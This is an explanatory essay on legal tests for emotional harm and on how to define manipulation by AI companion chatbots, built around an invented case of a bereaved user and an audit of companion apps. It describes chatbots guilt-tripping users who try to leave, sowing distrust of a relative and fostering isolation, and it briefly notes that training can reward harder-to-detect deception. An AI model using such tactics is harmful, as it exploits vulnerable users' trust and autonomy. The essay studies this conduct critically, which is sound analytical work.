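# Emotional Harm in Law and the Definition of AI Manipulation

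## What a definition of emotional harm or manipulation has to do

Emotional harm is injury to a person's mind or feelings, from a lasting illness to a passing upset. Legislatures and courts have tried for more than a century to define when causing it is a legal wrong. Some of their tests depend on a medical diagnosis or the severity of the distress. Others depend on outrageous conduct, a pattern of control over someone's daily life, or the abuse of a position of trust.

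Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, though researchers dispute exactly what that requires. It is related to emotional harm, but either often occurs without the other. For example, people in grief are in pain, usually without anyone having manipulated them, and a skilled manipulator can leave a victim feeling fine.

Chatbots have made defining manipulation a practical problem. Legislators want to ban manipulative AI, researchers want to count manipulative messages, and developers want to train models that don't send them. All of them need an operational definition, meaning one precise enough that different people applying it to the same case reach the same answer. The definition also has to pick out the right cases, using evidence available to the person applying it. "Any message containing the word *lonely*" is operational but nearly useless,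 because it picks out the wrong cases.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a recently bereaved woman talks every night to a companion chatbot, an app people use more for friendship or romance than for tasks. When she says goodnight, it replies that it will be lonely once she logs off. When she mentions her sister, its replies cast doubt on the sister's motives. After four months she has dropped her friends and bought a yearly plan, and she says she is happy.

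Two variants each change one thing. In the illness variant, she becomes clinically depressed. In the ignored variant, the chatbot sends the same messages, but she ignores them.

The goodnight messages are close to what commercial apps already produce. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used a language model to hold 200 conversations on each of six companion apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used at least one of six tactics that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. One reply was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used none of these tactics. The conversations were too short to show what four months of such replies do to anyone, and they included nothing like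 the remarks about the sister.

### Illness, distress and loss of free choice

In the illness variant, the woman has a psychiatric injury, a mental disorder that medicine recognises and an expert can diagnose. Several legal systems count emotional harm only if it amounts to such an injury. The Australian Treasury's *Mental Harm* (2019) explains that in Australia a person with no physical injury can recover compensation for mental harm only by showing a recognised psychiatric illness, which normally requires expert evidence.

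Distress, such as fear, humiliation or a month of bad sleep, is painful emotion that is not itself a diagnosed illness. It is far more common than illness, so courts have been warier of it.

In the basic case, the woman is not ill and reports no pain, so if somebody has wronged her, the injury must be a loss of free choice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. It divides autonomy into authenticity (the values and motives are really one's own) and agency (one has the opportunity and freedom to act on them). Nobody has confined her, so the doubt is about authenticity. She may have dropped her friends because she had tired of them, or because of four months of nightly suggestion. Her report that she is happy can't settle this, since a successfully manipulated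 person might say the same. But a definition that lets others disregard her report altogether also has a serious fault, because it lets them overrule an adult about her own life.

An outsider also cannot assume that the app is bad for her. Bengio and colleagues found mixed evidence on companion chatbots. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and at least one found no measurable effect on dependence or social health.

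### Crimes, civil claims and the parts of a wrong

The state prosecutes a crime, and a convicted defendant faces punishment. In a civil claim, one party sues another, usually for money (damages). The burden of proof normally falls on whoever brings the case, but the standard of proof differs. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant must show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Lawyers unofficially call these the 99% test and the 51% test, according to ICLR's *Burden and standard of proof*, a glossary entry for English law. The usual reason for the gap, given in the Open University's *Different levels of proof*, is that the state has huge resources and the defendant may lose their liberty, whereas civil parties are, at least in theory, better matched. If a court thought it 70% likely that the chatbot caused the woman's depression, that would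 be enough to prove causation in a civil claim but not in a prosecution.

Lawyers break each wrong into elements, and the prosecutor or claimant has to prove every one. A guide to the federal criminal code from Australia's Attorney-General's Department sorts the physical elements into conduct, circumstance and result. Sending the goodnight messages is conduct, the woman's bereavement is a circumstance, and her depression is a result. When a rule requires a result, the prosecutor or claimant also has to prove that the conduct caused it, which is difficult here because bereavement can cause depression by itself.

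Most crimes and many civil wrongs add an element of fault, which concerns the defendant's state of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, uses a ladder of four steps, which *The Essence of Culpability* ranks from most to least blameworthy:

- purpose: the person wants the result;
- knowledge: the person is practically certain that it will follow;
- recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it;
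- negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk, and unreasonably so.

Many statutes use the word "intention", which covers purpose and often knowledge too. A product manager acts with purpose if she orders goodbye messages that make lonely users feel guilty so that they will cut off their families. She is reckless if she reads test results showing that some users do this and ships the product anyway. She is at most negligent if she never thought to look. A court doesn't have to decide whether the software has a state of mind in any of these examples.

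### Conduct tests and effect tests

Anyone defining emotional harm or manipulation has to choose between an effect test and a conduct test. An effect test requires that the victim was harmed or changed in some way, while a conduct test depends only on what the defendant did. The casebook publisher H2O illustrates the same choice in criminal law by contrasting burglary with homicide. A burglar commits the crime by breaking in with the intent to commit a felony, even if nothing further happens, whereas homicide requires a death.

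In the invented case, a test that requires a diagnosed illness covers only the version in which the woman becomes ill. A conduct test treats all three versions alike because the messages are identical. That seems right if the aim is to stop a company from sending them, but odd if the aim is compensation, since the woman who ignored the messages has lost nothing.

American tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, uses both approaches. In *The Future of Emotional Harm*, Grey (2015) explains that the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (IIED) focuses on how extreme the conduct was, and courts largely presume that harm followed. The claim for negligently caused distress focuses on the harm.

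A rule can also be based on the likely effects of conduct, without requiring proof that they occurred. Under the *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018*, a prosecutor must show that a reasonable person would consider a course of behaviour likely to cause a partner or ex-partner physical or psychological harm, and that the accused intended such harm or was reckless about it. The prosecutor need not show that harm occurred, although either side may bring evidence about whether it did. The reasonable person test depends on how an ordinary person in the stated circumstances would see or react to the conduct.

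Anyone who prefers an effect test must still specify which effect counts. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, De Freitas and colleagues had a chatbot answer goodbyes either neutrally or with one of five tactics from their audit. On average, people stayed another 16 seconds after the neutral reply and 42 seconds after the "I exist solely for you" message. The message changed behaviour, but an extra 26 seconds is not an injury. The participants had also met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to how someone would respond after four months of use.

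### Five difficulties

Emotional harm has no independent outward sign, and no clear line separates it from the upsets of ordinary life. It varies with the victim, it often builds up from small acts, and lawful speech often causes it. Every test that courts have tried responds in part to at least one of these difficulties, but most of them make another one worse.

A court can see a broken arm on an X-ray, but it usually has to rely on the sufferer's own account to judge whether emotional harm exists and how severe it is. Grey describes a Kansas case that shows the effect of courts' fear of invented claims. In 2002 a driver left four-year-old Daniel Ware asleep on a school bus, and the boy woke and walked off alone. Months later he was vomiting at the prospect of another bus trip, and he was diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. The preschool disputed neither the diagnosis nor its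 cause, but the family lost because Kansas law required a physical injury or impact. The appeal court defended that requirement as a guard against feigned distress. Grey argues that advances in neuroscience have weakened this worry and that juries should weigh the evidence case by case. That may be right for trauma, but it is hard to see how a brain scan could show whether a woman's choice to drop her friends was her own.

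The same court called distress "a common experience of life". Bereavement, divorce and dismissal all hurt, and a law that compensated every hurt would have no limit. In *Re-thinking the Requirement for a "Recognisable Psychiatric Illness"*, Hafeez-Baig and English describe a spectrum of mental disturbance with no clear dividing line. They doubt that anyone can formulate a criterion for the cases that are worse than ordinary sorrow but fall short of a recognised illness. Influence also varies by degree, and mild forms are common, such as a friend saying "stay a bit longer".

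A remark that one person laughs off can seriously harm another. Under Canadian negligence law, as Mondaq's *Physical and Mental Injury Equal Under the Law* explains, a mental injury must be reasonably foreseeable in a person of ordinary fortitude. This protects defendants from liability for reactions they could not have expected, but leaves fragile people less protected. The law also gives special protection to certain groups, such as children. DiPaola and Calo object in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability* that vulnerability comes and goes, so an adult in the middle of a trauma may be easy to exploit yet belong to no protected group. The bereaved woman is in that position, and she has presumably told the chatbot about her loss, so the company can hardly claim that it had no means of knowing. Much then depends on whether the reasonable person must consider the effect on any user or on a user who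 has talked about a death every night since spring.

No single message in the invented case is remarkable. Any harm comes from the accumulation of messages over a hundred or so nights, so anyone who examines them one at a time will miss it. The Scottish Act deals with accumulation by defining the offence as a *course* of behaviour, on at least two occasions, and by listing effects that take time to produce, including dependence and isolation from friends and relatives.

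A definition also has to allow for lawful speech, such as telling a woman that you will miss her or that you distrust her sister. The Scottish Act expressly counts saying something as behaviour, but it gives the accused a defence that the behaviour was reasonable in the circumstances. Something like that defence is hard to do without, because if the sister really is after the woman's money, a good friend would give such a warning in much the same words. Whether the warning is manipulative depends on whether it is true and why the speaker gave it, and the words alone don't show either.

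### Where manipulation by AI needs a definition

The most familiar place for such a definition is a law. Legislators write the definition, companies try to obey it in advance, and regulators, prosecutors and judges apply it afterwards, usually case by case and with the other side able to respond. A definition that is too narrow leaves injured people without a remedy, while one that is too broad threatens ordinary persuasion with penalties and may lead companies to withdraw things that people value. DiPaola and Calo describe a protective measure that misfired. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, citing the risk to minors, ordered the maker of the companion app Replika to stop collecting Italian users' data. The company, apparently in response, ended erotic conversation on the app. Some adults had formed romantic attachments to their chatbots, and they reacted so badly that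 the company posted information about suicide prevention. It later restored the feature for users who had joined before February 2023.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model or product in which researchers apply a definition to hundreds or thousands of conversations, using human coders or another AI model. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, two coders sorted every reply using short written definitions. Their agreement was 0.91 or above for each app, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the definitions could be applied consistently. But coders can agree on how to apply a definition that is wrong. The most common category, "premature exit", covers any reply that makes users feel they are leaving too soon, which includes things many affectionate people say when someone leaves. Too loose a definition counts warmth as manipulation, while too tight a one passes a product that is separating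 people from their families. Developers and regulators may then act on the wrong number without reading the conversations.

A developer writes a training specification to describe how its model should behave, and uses it to produce or grade training data. Human raters or a grading model apply it to draft replies, and training then pushes the model towards whatever scored well. Unlike a court case, this process has no defendant to argue back and no appeal, and any error spreads to every user at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers who train a model to promote users' autonomy or wellbeing must choose between what people want in the moment and what they say they want after reflection. They also warn that training for truthful answers can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect. A rule against manipulation could plausibly fail in the same way. If the rule forbids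 only the sentence about being lonely, the model may learn to keep the woman talking in some way the rule does not mention. If it forbids every appeal to feeling, the model may not be able to tell her that her sister probably misses her.

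## Psychiatric injury and ordinary distress

Many courts rely on doctors to decide which emotional harm counts. Under the recognised-illness rule, only psychiatric injury counts, so grief, fear and humiliation are not enough by themselves, however intense. English courts use the rule in both criminal and civil cases.

### Bodily harm in English criminal law

English prosecutors still rely on the Offences against the Person Act 1861 for most cases of injury. Section 47 punishes an assault that causes "actual bodily harm", and section 20 punishes inflicting "grievous" (really serious) bodily harm. Each offence carries up to five years in prison. Neither section mentions mental injury, so judges had to decide whether it could count as bodily harm.

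In May 1991 an engagement ring disappeared from a house in south London, and the household suspected the lodger, a French student called Sidney Martins. Mike Chan-Fook, whose fiancée owned the ring, questioned Martins aggressively, dragged him upstairs and locked him in his room. Martins tried to escape through the window, fell and broke his wrist. He said that Chan-Fook had also hit him, which Chan-Fook denied. Prosecutors argued that even if the assault had caused no physical injury, Martins's mental state was actual bodily harm. Their only evidence of this was his testimony that he had felt abused, humiliated and very frightened. The judge told the jury that a "hysterical or nervous condition" could be enough, and they convicted Chan-Fook.

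In *Regina v Mike Chan Fook* (1993), usually cited as *R v Chan-Fook* (1994), the Court of Appeal quashed a conviction. It accepted that the body includes the brain and nervous system, so psychiatric injury can be bodily harm. But it excluded "mere emotions such as fear or distress", and it required prosecutors to prove a psychiatric injury with expert evidence unless the defence admits it. The court reasoned partly that making someone fear immediate violence is already a simple assault, so if that fear counted as bodily harm, many simple assaults would automatically become a more serious offence.

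Two harassment cases then reached the House of Lords, at that time the UK's highest court. In one, a man named Ireland repeatedly phoned three women over three months in 1994, mostly at night, and said nothing, sometimes breathing heavily. In the other, a man named Burstow harassed a woman who had ended a social relationship with him. Over eight months in 1995, he made silent and abusive calls, distributed offensive cards in her street, secretly photographed her and her family, and sent her a menacing note. A psychiatrist found she had a severe depressive illness. Both men argued that a Victorian statute about bodily harm could not cover psychiatric illness.

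In *Regina v. Burstow; Regina v. Ireland* (1997), the House of Lords upheld both convictions. Lord Steyn accepted that legislators would not have had psychiatric illness in mind when they passed the 1861 Act, but held that courts must read it in the light of current science. Bodily harm therefore includes recognisable psychiatric illness, but not simple fear or trouble coping with everyday life, and psychiatrists must distinguish the illness from the distress. The judges also held that a person can "inflict" such harm without using force, and that even a silent phone call can be an assault if it makes the victim fear immediate violence. In principle, someone could now commit a serious offence against the person through messages alone, provided the victim became ill.

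In the third case, *R v Dhaliwal*, nobody could prove an illness. On 22 February 2005 a woman hanged herself at the family home. Her diary, her relatives' statements and police and medical records suggested that her husband had abused her for years, mainly psychologically but sometimes violently. That evening he had struck her on the forehead, and his bangle had cut her. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter and inflicting grievous bodily harm, and consulted three experts, none of whom had interviewed her. A clinical psychologist found features of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, but not enough evidence to diagnose either. One psychiatrist diagnosed a depressive disorder, while another could not identify any illness.

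The prosecutors conceded that no reasonable jury could be sure she had been ill, because the experts disagreed. They argued instead that psychological injury short of illness should count as bodily harm. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in its anonymised judgment, *R v D* (2006). The judges thought the change would blur a line settled in both civil and criminal law, and that conflicting medical opinion would add to the uncertainty. The husband was therefore acquitted without a trial.

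The judges accepted that the case would have gone ahead if prosecutors had relied only on the psychiatrist who diagnosed depression. The outcome therefore depended on the opinions of two other experts, not on anything the husband did. The recognised-illness rule was not the only obstacle. The judges considered it at least arguable that unlawful violence that drives a fragile person to suicide could be manslaughter, but prosecutors had declined to argue that the final blow caused the wife's death. In the same year, another English court held that cutting off a woman's ponytail without her consent could be actual bodily harm. Parliament later created an offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, which does not require a diagnosis.

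### Negligence, from physical impact to *Paul*

A person can sue in negligence when someone else's failure to take reasonable care has harmed them. Nineteenth-century courts looked for physical evidence that mental harm was genuine. *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, 2025) traces the history back to 1888, when the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, rejected a claim by a woman who fell ill after a train nearly hit her.

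American courts developed similar rules. Under the impact rule, claimants had to show that something had struck or touched them. New York's highest court used it in 1896 to reject the claim of a woman who miscarried after a team of horses stopped with their heads on either side of her. Many states later accepted physical symptoms of distress in place of an impact. Neither rule is a good test of whether a claimant is honest. A trivial bump satisfies the impact rule, but terror at a near miss does not. Under the symptoms rule, Daniel Ware, the boy left on the Kansas school bus, lost despite an undisputed diagnosis.

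Some American workers' compensation schemes, which insure people against injury at work, still treat mental injury differently depending on whether a physical injury is involved. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *PTSD and mental injuries* explains that Minnesota covers mental stress that causes a physical injury, and physical injury that causes a mental one. The state does not cover mental stress that causes only mental injury, except for some cases of post-traumatic stress disorder since October 2013.

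English judges stopped requiring a physical impact in 1901, and eventually used diagnosis to limit claims instead. In a 1970 case, a woman had seen a car plough into her family's picnic, killing her husband and injuring her children. A psychiatrist described her condition as a "recognisable psychiatric illness". Lord Denning adopted the phrase in his judgment, and later judges made it a requirement.

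Secondary victims, the English term for people who suffer because of what happened to someone else, need more than a diagnosis to win a claim. In *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1992), ten people who had lost relatives in the crush at Hillsborough football stadium sued the police chief, who had admitted negligence, and all ten lost. The court held that watching on television was not equivalent to being there, and that identifying a son's body in the mortuary came too late. One man was at the ground and lost two brothers, but he had not proved a close enough bond with them. As later judges restated the rule, a secondary victim must have a close tie of love and affection with the person hurt, must have been present at the accident or its immediate aftermath, and must have perceived it directly.

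The question in *Paul* was whether there had to be an accident at all. In January 2014 Mr Paul had a cardiac arrest while shopping with his daughters, aged nine and twelve, who saw him fall and hit his head on the pavement. They alleged that a hospital had negligently failed to find his heart disease 14 months earlier. The court heard their case with two others, in which parents had watched a daughter die or found her minutes after her death. Everyone agreed that all the claimants had recognised psychiatric illnesses.

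In *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the UK Supreme Court rejected the relatives' claims by six votes to one. The majority held that a secondary victim must have witnessed an accident, meaning an unexpected event that injures or endangers someone by violent external means. An accident happens at a particular time and place, so a court can usually tell who was there, whereas an illness may develop over months. The majority also held that a doctor's duty does not extend to protecting a patient's relatives from seeing the patient die. Lower courts had been asking whether what the relative saw was "horrifying" enough, but the majority rejected that test because there is "no available Richter scale of horror".

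Lord Burrows, who dissented, would have treated the death itself as the relevant event. He objected that the majority's rule would defeat relatives' claims in virtually every medical negligence case. A *Modern Law Review* note, summarised in Inner Temple Library's *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court* (2025), argues that earlier cases did not require an accident and that the concept of an accident is less certain than the majority suggested. The majority left open whether a relative could claim after watching a patient react violently to a wrong injection.

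The majority started from the principle that English law generally does not compensate people for the effects of another person's death or injury, whether psychological, physical or financial. The accident requirement limits an exception to that principle and does not rest on doubts about mental illness. In manipulation, the victim is usually the person targeted, so the accident requirement has little bearing on it and the diagnosis requirement matters much more.

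### Compensation without a diagnosis

The Supreme Court of Canada dropped that requirement in *Saadati v Moorhead* (2017). Saadati had been in five road collisions, and the trial judge found that the second had caused him psychological injury, according to the law firm BLG's *Proving Mental Injury* (2017). The judge relied on friends and relatives who described how his personality had changed, not on an expert diagnosis. An appeal court overturned the award because he had no diagnosis, and the Supreme Court restored it.

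The Supreme Court's main argument was that the law should treat mental and physical injuries equally. Law Times' *No necessary relationship between reasonably foreseeable mental injury and diagnostic classification* reports that the judges saw no good reason to require a diagnosis for mental injuries when the law requires none for physical ones. McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court concludes there is no need to prove psychiatric illness* explains that a claimant must still show a disturbance that is "serious and prolonged" and goes beyond ordinary upset. The defendant can call experts to dispute this, according to Mondaq's *Saadati v Moorhead*. The practical change may be modest, since many people who meet this standard would probably qualify for a diagnosis anyway.

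European Union data protection law sets a much lower threshold. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation if a breach of its rules causes them "non-material damage", which can include distress. Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings for advertising. According to JD Supra's *Österreichische Post*, one man was offended that it had linked him with a particular party and sought €1,000 for great upset, loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure.

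According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Orrick's *Groundbreaking Decision in Europe* (2023) explains that the judges reasoned that the GDPR intends a broad concept of damage and that the rules should apply uniformly across the EU. Claimants must still prove that the breach caused them damage, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft adds that they cannot recover punitive damages. A commentary in EU Law Live complains that the judges could have defined non-material damage much more clearly.

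The Court of Justice has partly answered that complaint in later rulings. In December 2023, in a case about data hackers stole from Bulgaria's tax agency, it held that fear of misuse can itself be non-material damage. In January 2024, it held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough. Staff at the electronics retailer MediaMarktSaturn had handed a customer's documents to someone else and recovered them within about half an hour, apparently unread. In September 2025, in a case against Quirin Privatbank, the court accepted that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can qualify if the claimant proves them and shows that the breach caused them.

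Such a low threshold is easier to defend in data protection than in negligence. A data protection claimant must first prove a breach of the GDPR, whose rules already define the wrongful conduct, so the harm requirement does not have to separate wrongs from ordinary upsets. In negligence, the only standard of conduct is reasonable care, so courts rely far more on the type of harm to exclude claims for ordinary upsets.

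### Arguments over the medical line

Supporters of the medical line argue that a diagnosis gives the court evidence besides the claimant's word, from a professional who works with published criteria. But psychiatrists depend heavily on what patients tell them, and in *Dhaliwal* the two psychiatrists disagreed. A medical expert told the Law Commission, which reviews English law, that the overlap between mental health and illness was too large a "grey area" for the law to rely on the distinction in this way. The Canadian rule allows expert evidence but does not require it. However, "serious and prolonged" is vaguer than a list of symptoms, so two judges could easily disagree about the same claimant.

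The floodgates argument is that accepting one kind of claim will let in an unmanageable number of others. Lord Wilberforce made it in *McLoughlin v O'Brian* (1983), and also worried about fraud, longer trials and liability out of proportion to the defendant's carelessness. The majority in *Paul* reviewed a later list of such worries and gave significant weight only to disproportionate liability. The claimants' lawyers said that similar claims had been "a trickle, not a flood" after a mother won a medical negligence case in 2002. That is weak evidence for dropping the diagnosis requirement, because those claimants still had to meet it. The Canadian judges answered that the other elements of negligence, such as foreseeability and causation, are enough to limit liability.

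Disproportionate liability is a serious concern with chatbots. A company can change one goodbye message for millions of users at once, and if users could sue over every passing upset, a small mistake could bankrupt it. But a company that keeps a harmful message because it raises revenue deserves less sympathy than a driver who causes a crash by looking away for a second.

Fair notice is the idea that people should be able to know in advance what the law forbids. It matters most in criminal law, and the judges in *Dhaliwal* relied on something close to it when they said that a recognised-illness rule lets lawyers advise prosecutors and defendants with reasonable certainty. But that certainty comes after the event, because a man who torments his wife cannot know whether she will develop a diagnosable disorder, let alone whether three experts will agree that she has. A rule that described the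 forbidden conduct would give him better notice.

Critics also object that doctors didn't write the diagnostic manuals for legal use. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the best known, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), to help clinicians classify and treat patients. The *Saadati* judgment, quoted by the law firm AHBL, calls it "inherently suspect as a matter of legal methodology" to limit compensation to conditions identifiable with such tools. Some legislators have nevertheless tied the law more closely to the manual. Since March 2024, the Australian state of Victoria has compensated mental injuries at work only if a doctor has diagnosed them under the latest version of the DSM, according to WorkSafe Victoria's *Practice directive*. The injury must also cause significant dysfunction, which addresses the objection that a diagnosis reveals little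 about how badly someone is affected.

Victoria's rule also means that a new edition of an American manual can change who gets compensated in Melbourne. The effect may be small. When the DSM's fifth edition came out in 2013, The Conversation's *DSM-5 won't increase mental health work claims* predicted that slightly lower thresholds for some disorders would not increase claims, partly because clinicians rarely apply the criteria rigorously. That makes new editions less worrying, but it undermines the argument from proof. Sometimes a revision does move the line between ordinary distress and psychiatric illness. In 1998 Lord Griffiths described grief as "different in kind from psychiatric illness", yet in 2022 the DSM added prolonged grief disorder. Lord Steyn said in *Burstow* that courts can only act on the best scientific understanding of the day. That is reasonable, but it means people with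 the same symptoms can win or lose depending on when they sue.

The most serious objection is that the line excludes real suffering. Lord Steyn conceded this in 1998, writing that the law cannot compensate all emotional suffering, "even if it is acute and truly debilitating". Defenders of the rule can reply that other laws should deal with especially bad conduct. That reply has limits in England, because even the claim for intentionally caused harm requires physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness. The claim began with *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), and the Supreme Court restated it in *Rhodes v OPO* (2015).

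### The bereaved woman and the chatbot

In the illness variant, the woman's clinical depression counts as a psychiatric injury, but to succeed in negligence she would also have to show that the company owed her a duty to take care of her mental health, and that its messages, and not only her bereavement, caused the depression. Prosecutors using section 20 would have to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, along with intention or recklessness. If her sister became ill from watching her decline, the sister's claim would probably fail in England because she had not witnessed an accident.

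The exact diagnosis could matter too. If the messages had deepened her grief without making her clinically depressed, she could not yet be diagnosed with prolonged grief disorder after four months, because for adults the DSM requires at least a year to have passed since the death.

If she had merely cried every night for a month, she could not recover damages under English negligence law, and a Canadian judge might well find that a month was not long enough. She could get compensation under EU law only if the company had broken data protection rules and that breach had caused her distress. The company might, for example, have used what she had said about the death without a lawful basis.

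In the basic case she is happy, so all these claims fail. Lowering the threshold from illness to annoyance makes no difference, because each rule requires suffering and she reports none. The friends she has dropped do not count. She has no claim in the ignored variant either.

A medical threshold would be even harder to use when testing chatbots. A researcher with only a chat log is in much the same position as the experts in *Dhaliwal*, who had a diary covering five months and still disagreed. In the audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, a language model played the user, so there was no person to diagnose.

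## Intentional infliction of emotional distress

In American law, a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (IIED) has four elements: outrageous conduct, intention or recklessness, causation, and severe distress. The plaintiff usually doesn't need a medical diagnosis.

### From a pub joke to the Restatement

In the 1890s a man named Downton played a joke on Mrs Wilkinson, a pub landlord's wife in east London, by telling her that her husband had broken his legs on the way home from a race meeting. She spent 1 shilling and 10½ pence on fares to send her son and another helper to fetch him. The shock left her vomiting and ill for weeks. She could recover the fares under the law of deceit, because she had paid them in reliance on the lie. Deceit did not cover her illness, because it came from the shock of the news rather than from acting on it.

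In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), Mr Justice Wright held that a person commits a separate wrong by wilfully doing something "calculated" to cause physical harm and causing that harm. The UK Supreme Court later explained that "calculated" meant likely. Downton had meant only to joke, but Wright treated him as intending the obvious effect of his words, which lawyers call imputed intention. In 1919 an appeal court approved the decision and ruled for a woman who fell ill after a private detective's assistant posed as a policeman and accused her of writing to a German spy. England then had almost no reported cases of this kind for 70 years.

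American courts usually compensated distress only when the defendant had also committed some other wrong, such as assault, and they sometimes strained to find one. *Reformulating Outrage* (Fraker, 2008) describes a 1937 Georgia case in which an insurance adjuster berated a sick woman in hospital and tossed a coin onto her bed. The court held him liable for her distress on the theory that the coin had physically injured her. Railway passengers won damages more easily, in some cases because staff had called them a "swindler" or a "cheap skate".

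Intentional infliction of emotional distress became a separate claim through the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that courts may choose to adopt. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, writes the Restatement. Section 46 of the 1934 edition rejected claims for distress alone. After several scholars argued for a new claim, the Institute reversed its position in 1948 and made people liable for intentionally causing severe distress. One of those scholars, William Prosser, had warned that if every hurt feeling counted, "we should all be in court twice a week". He then led the second edition, and its 1965 version of section 46 also required "extreme and outrageous conduct". According to a draft of the third edition that Fraker cites, 45 American jurisdictions expressly followed the 1965 version. The third edition, published in 2012, replaced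 "distress" with "harm" but kept the meaning.

### Outrageous conduct

The Restatement's commentary describes outrageous conduct as going "beyond all possible bounds of decency". It excludes insults, threats and "petty oppressions", and suggests that an ordinary member of the community would exclaim "Outrageous!" on hearing the facts.

Courts have set a high bar for what counts as outrageous conduct. In *Harris v. Jones* (1977), Maryland's highest court collected examples from other states of conduct that was not outrageous enough. A policeman told a man that he was crazy as a bedbug, would go back to an asylum and would lose his children. A supervisor wrote to a paraplegic employee that the job existed only because of the employee's handicap. A mortgage lender abused a homeowner while wrongfully trying to foreclose. A Virginia claimant did win against an investigator who had obtained his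 photograph by deceit for a defence lawyer. The lawyer showed it to victims in child molestation cases, hoping they would identify the claimant as the culprit. He had nothing to do with the crimes, but the police questioned him and he had to appear repeatedly as a witness.

The outrageousness requirement excludes painful but legitimate conduct, which the intention and harm requirements cannot do by themselves. According to the commentary to the 2012 edition, an employer who dismisses someone often knows that severe distress will follow. If knowledge and distress were enough, such dismissals could lead to lawsuits, and so could most divorces.

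The requirement of outrageous conduct also helps with proof. A court cannot measure distress, but it can often establish what the defendant said or did, and under the 1965 commentary, outrageous conduct is important evidence that the distress was real. Fraker thinks judges naturally concentrate on conduct because the injury is so common and hard to assess.

Critics call the test circular because it defines what the law forbids as whatever a jury will find intolerable. Fraker complains that the list of exclusions gives courts and potential defendants little idea of what does create liability, and that many early claimants won cases based on exactly the insults and threats the list now excludes. Lord Neuberger, one of the judges in *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), objected similarly to an old English formula, "terror wrongfully induced", because calling the conduct wrongful assumes the answer. Partly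 because the outrage standard is so elastic, the US Supreme Court has barred the claim for some public speech, in *Hustler v Falwell* (1988) and *Snyder v Phelps* (2011).

The test isn't completely open-ended, because a judge must decide whether reasonable people could find the conduct outrageous before a jury decides whether it was. Past rulings also give lawyers some idea of how a court will treat an abusive supervisor, but much less idea of how it will treat a companion chatbot.

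### Abuse of power and known weakness

Two factors familiar from manipulation can make unkind conduct outrageous. One is the abuse of a position that gives the defendant authority over the victim or power to affect the victim's interests. The other is knowledge that the victim is unusually susceptible to distress. According to the commentary, conduct may become "heartless, flagrant, and outrageous" when the defendant proceeds despite that knowledge.

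Both factors were present in *Alcorn v Anbro Engineering* (1970). A Black employee alleged that his employer, knowing he was particularly vulnerable to such treatment, had insulted him with a racial slur and fired him without cause. The California Supreme Court let his claim proceed and said that an employee deserves more protection from insult than a stranger.

A defendant's knowledge of a weakness also affects how harm is measured. Claimants normally cannot recover for an exaggerated reaction, but a defendant who knew about the susceptibility cannot object that the reaction was exaggerated. This partly solves the problem that some victims are more susceptible than others. The law can expect ordinary toughness from people in general and still protect a person from someone who knows their particular weakness.

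The concern with power is older than the Restatement. Theis (1978), in *Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress*, traces the special duty of courtesy towards passengers to an 1823 case about a ship's captain, whose passengers could not get away from him. A chatbot company has less power than a captain in one sense, because its users can close the app. But it may know about their private distress, which a captain seldom knew about his passengers.

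Neither factor is enough by itself, because the commentary still requires "major outrage." Someone who uses trust and private knowledge to sell a lonely person a yearly plan may cause no distress, in which case these factors have nothing to aggravate.

### Intention or recklessness

The fault requirement in section 46 is met if the defendant wanted to cause severe distress, knew that it was practically certain, or deliberately disregarded a high probability of it. A claimant therefore need not prove intention, despite the name of the claim.

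Crump, in *Rethinking Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress*, argues that recklessness covers too much. He gives the example of a clumsy break-up, in which the person leaving usually knows that the other may be badly hurt and goes ahead anyway. A jury might well decide that this wasn't reckless, but only after the parties had spent thousands of dollars. The outrageousness requirement should stop most such cases early, but Crump considers it too ambiguous to rely on.

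For a company, recklessness matters more than intention, since few product managers want to make their customers miserable.

### Causation and severe distress in *Harris v Jones*

William Harris, aged 26, had stuttered all his life. In 1975 he worked at a General Motors car plant in Baltimore under a supervisor named Robert Jones. Over five months Jones mimicked his stutter more than 30 times, sometimes imitating how he shook his head when he struggled with a word. Two or three times a week Jones also told him not to get nervous. Harris asked for a transfer, but Jones refused. Harris also filed two grievances, after which the company told Jones to behave properly.

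Harris sued both Jones and General Motors. He testified that the mockery had left him "shaken up" and wanting to crawl into a hole and hide, and that his nerves and his stutter had got worse. The jury awarded him $3,500 in compensation and $15,000 in punitive damages.

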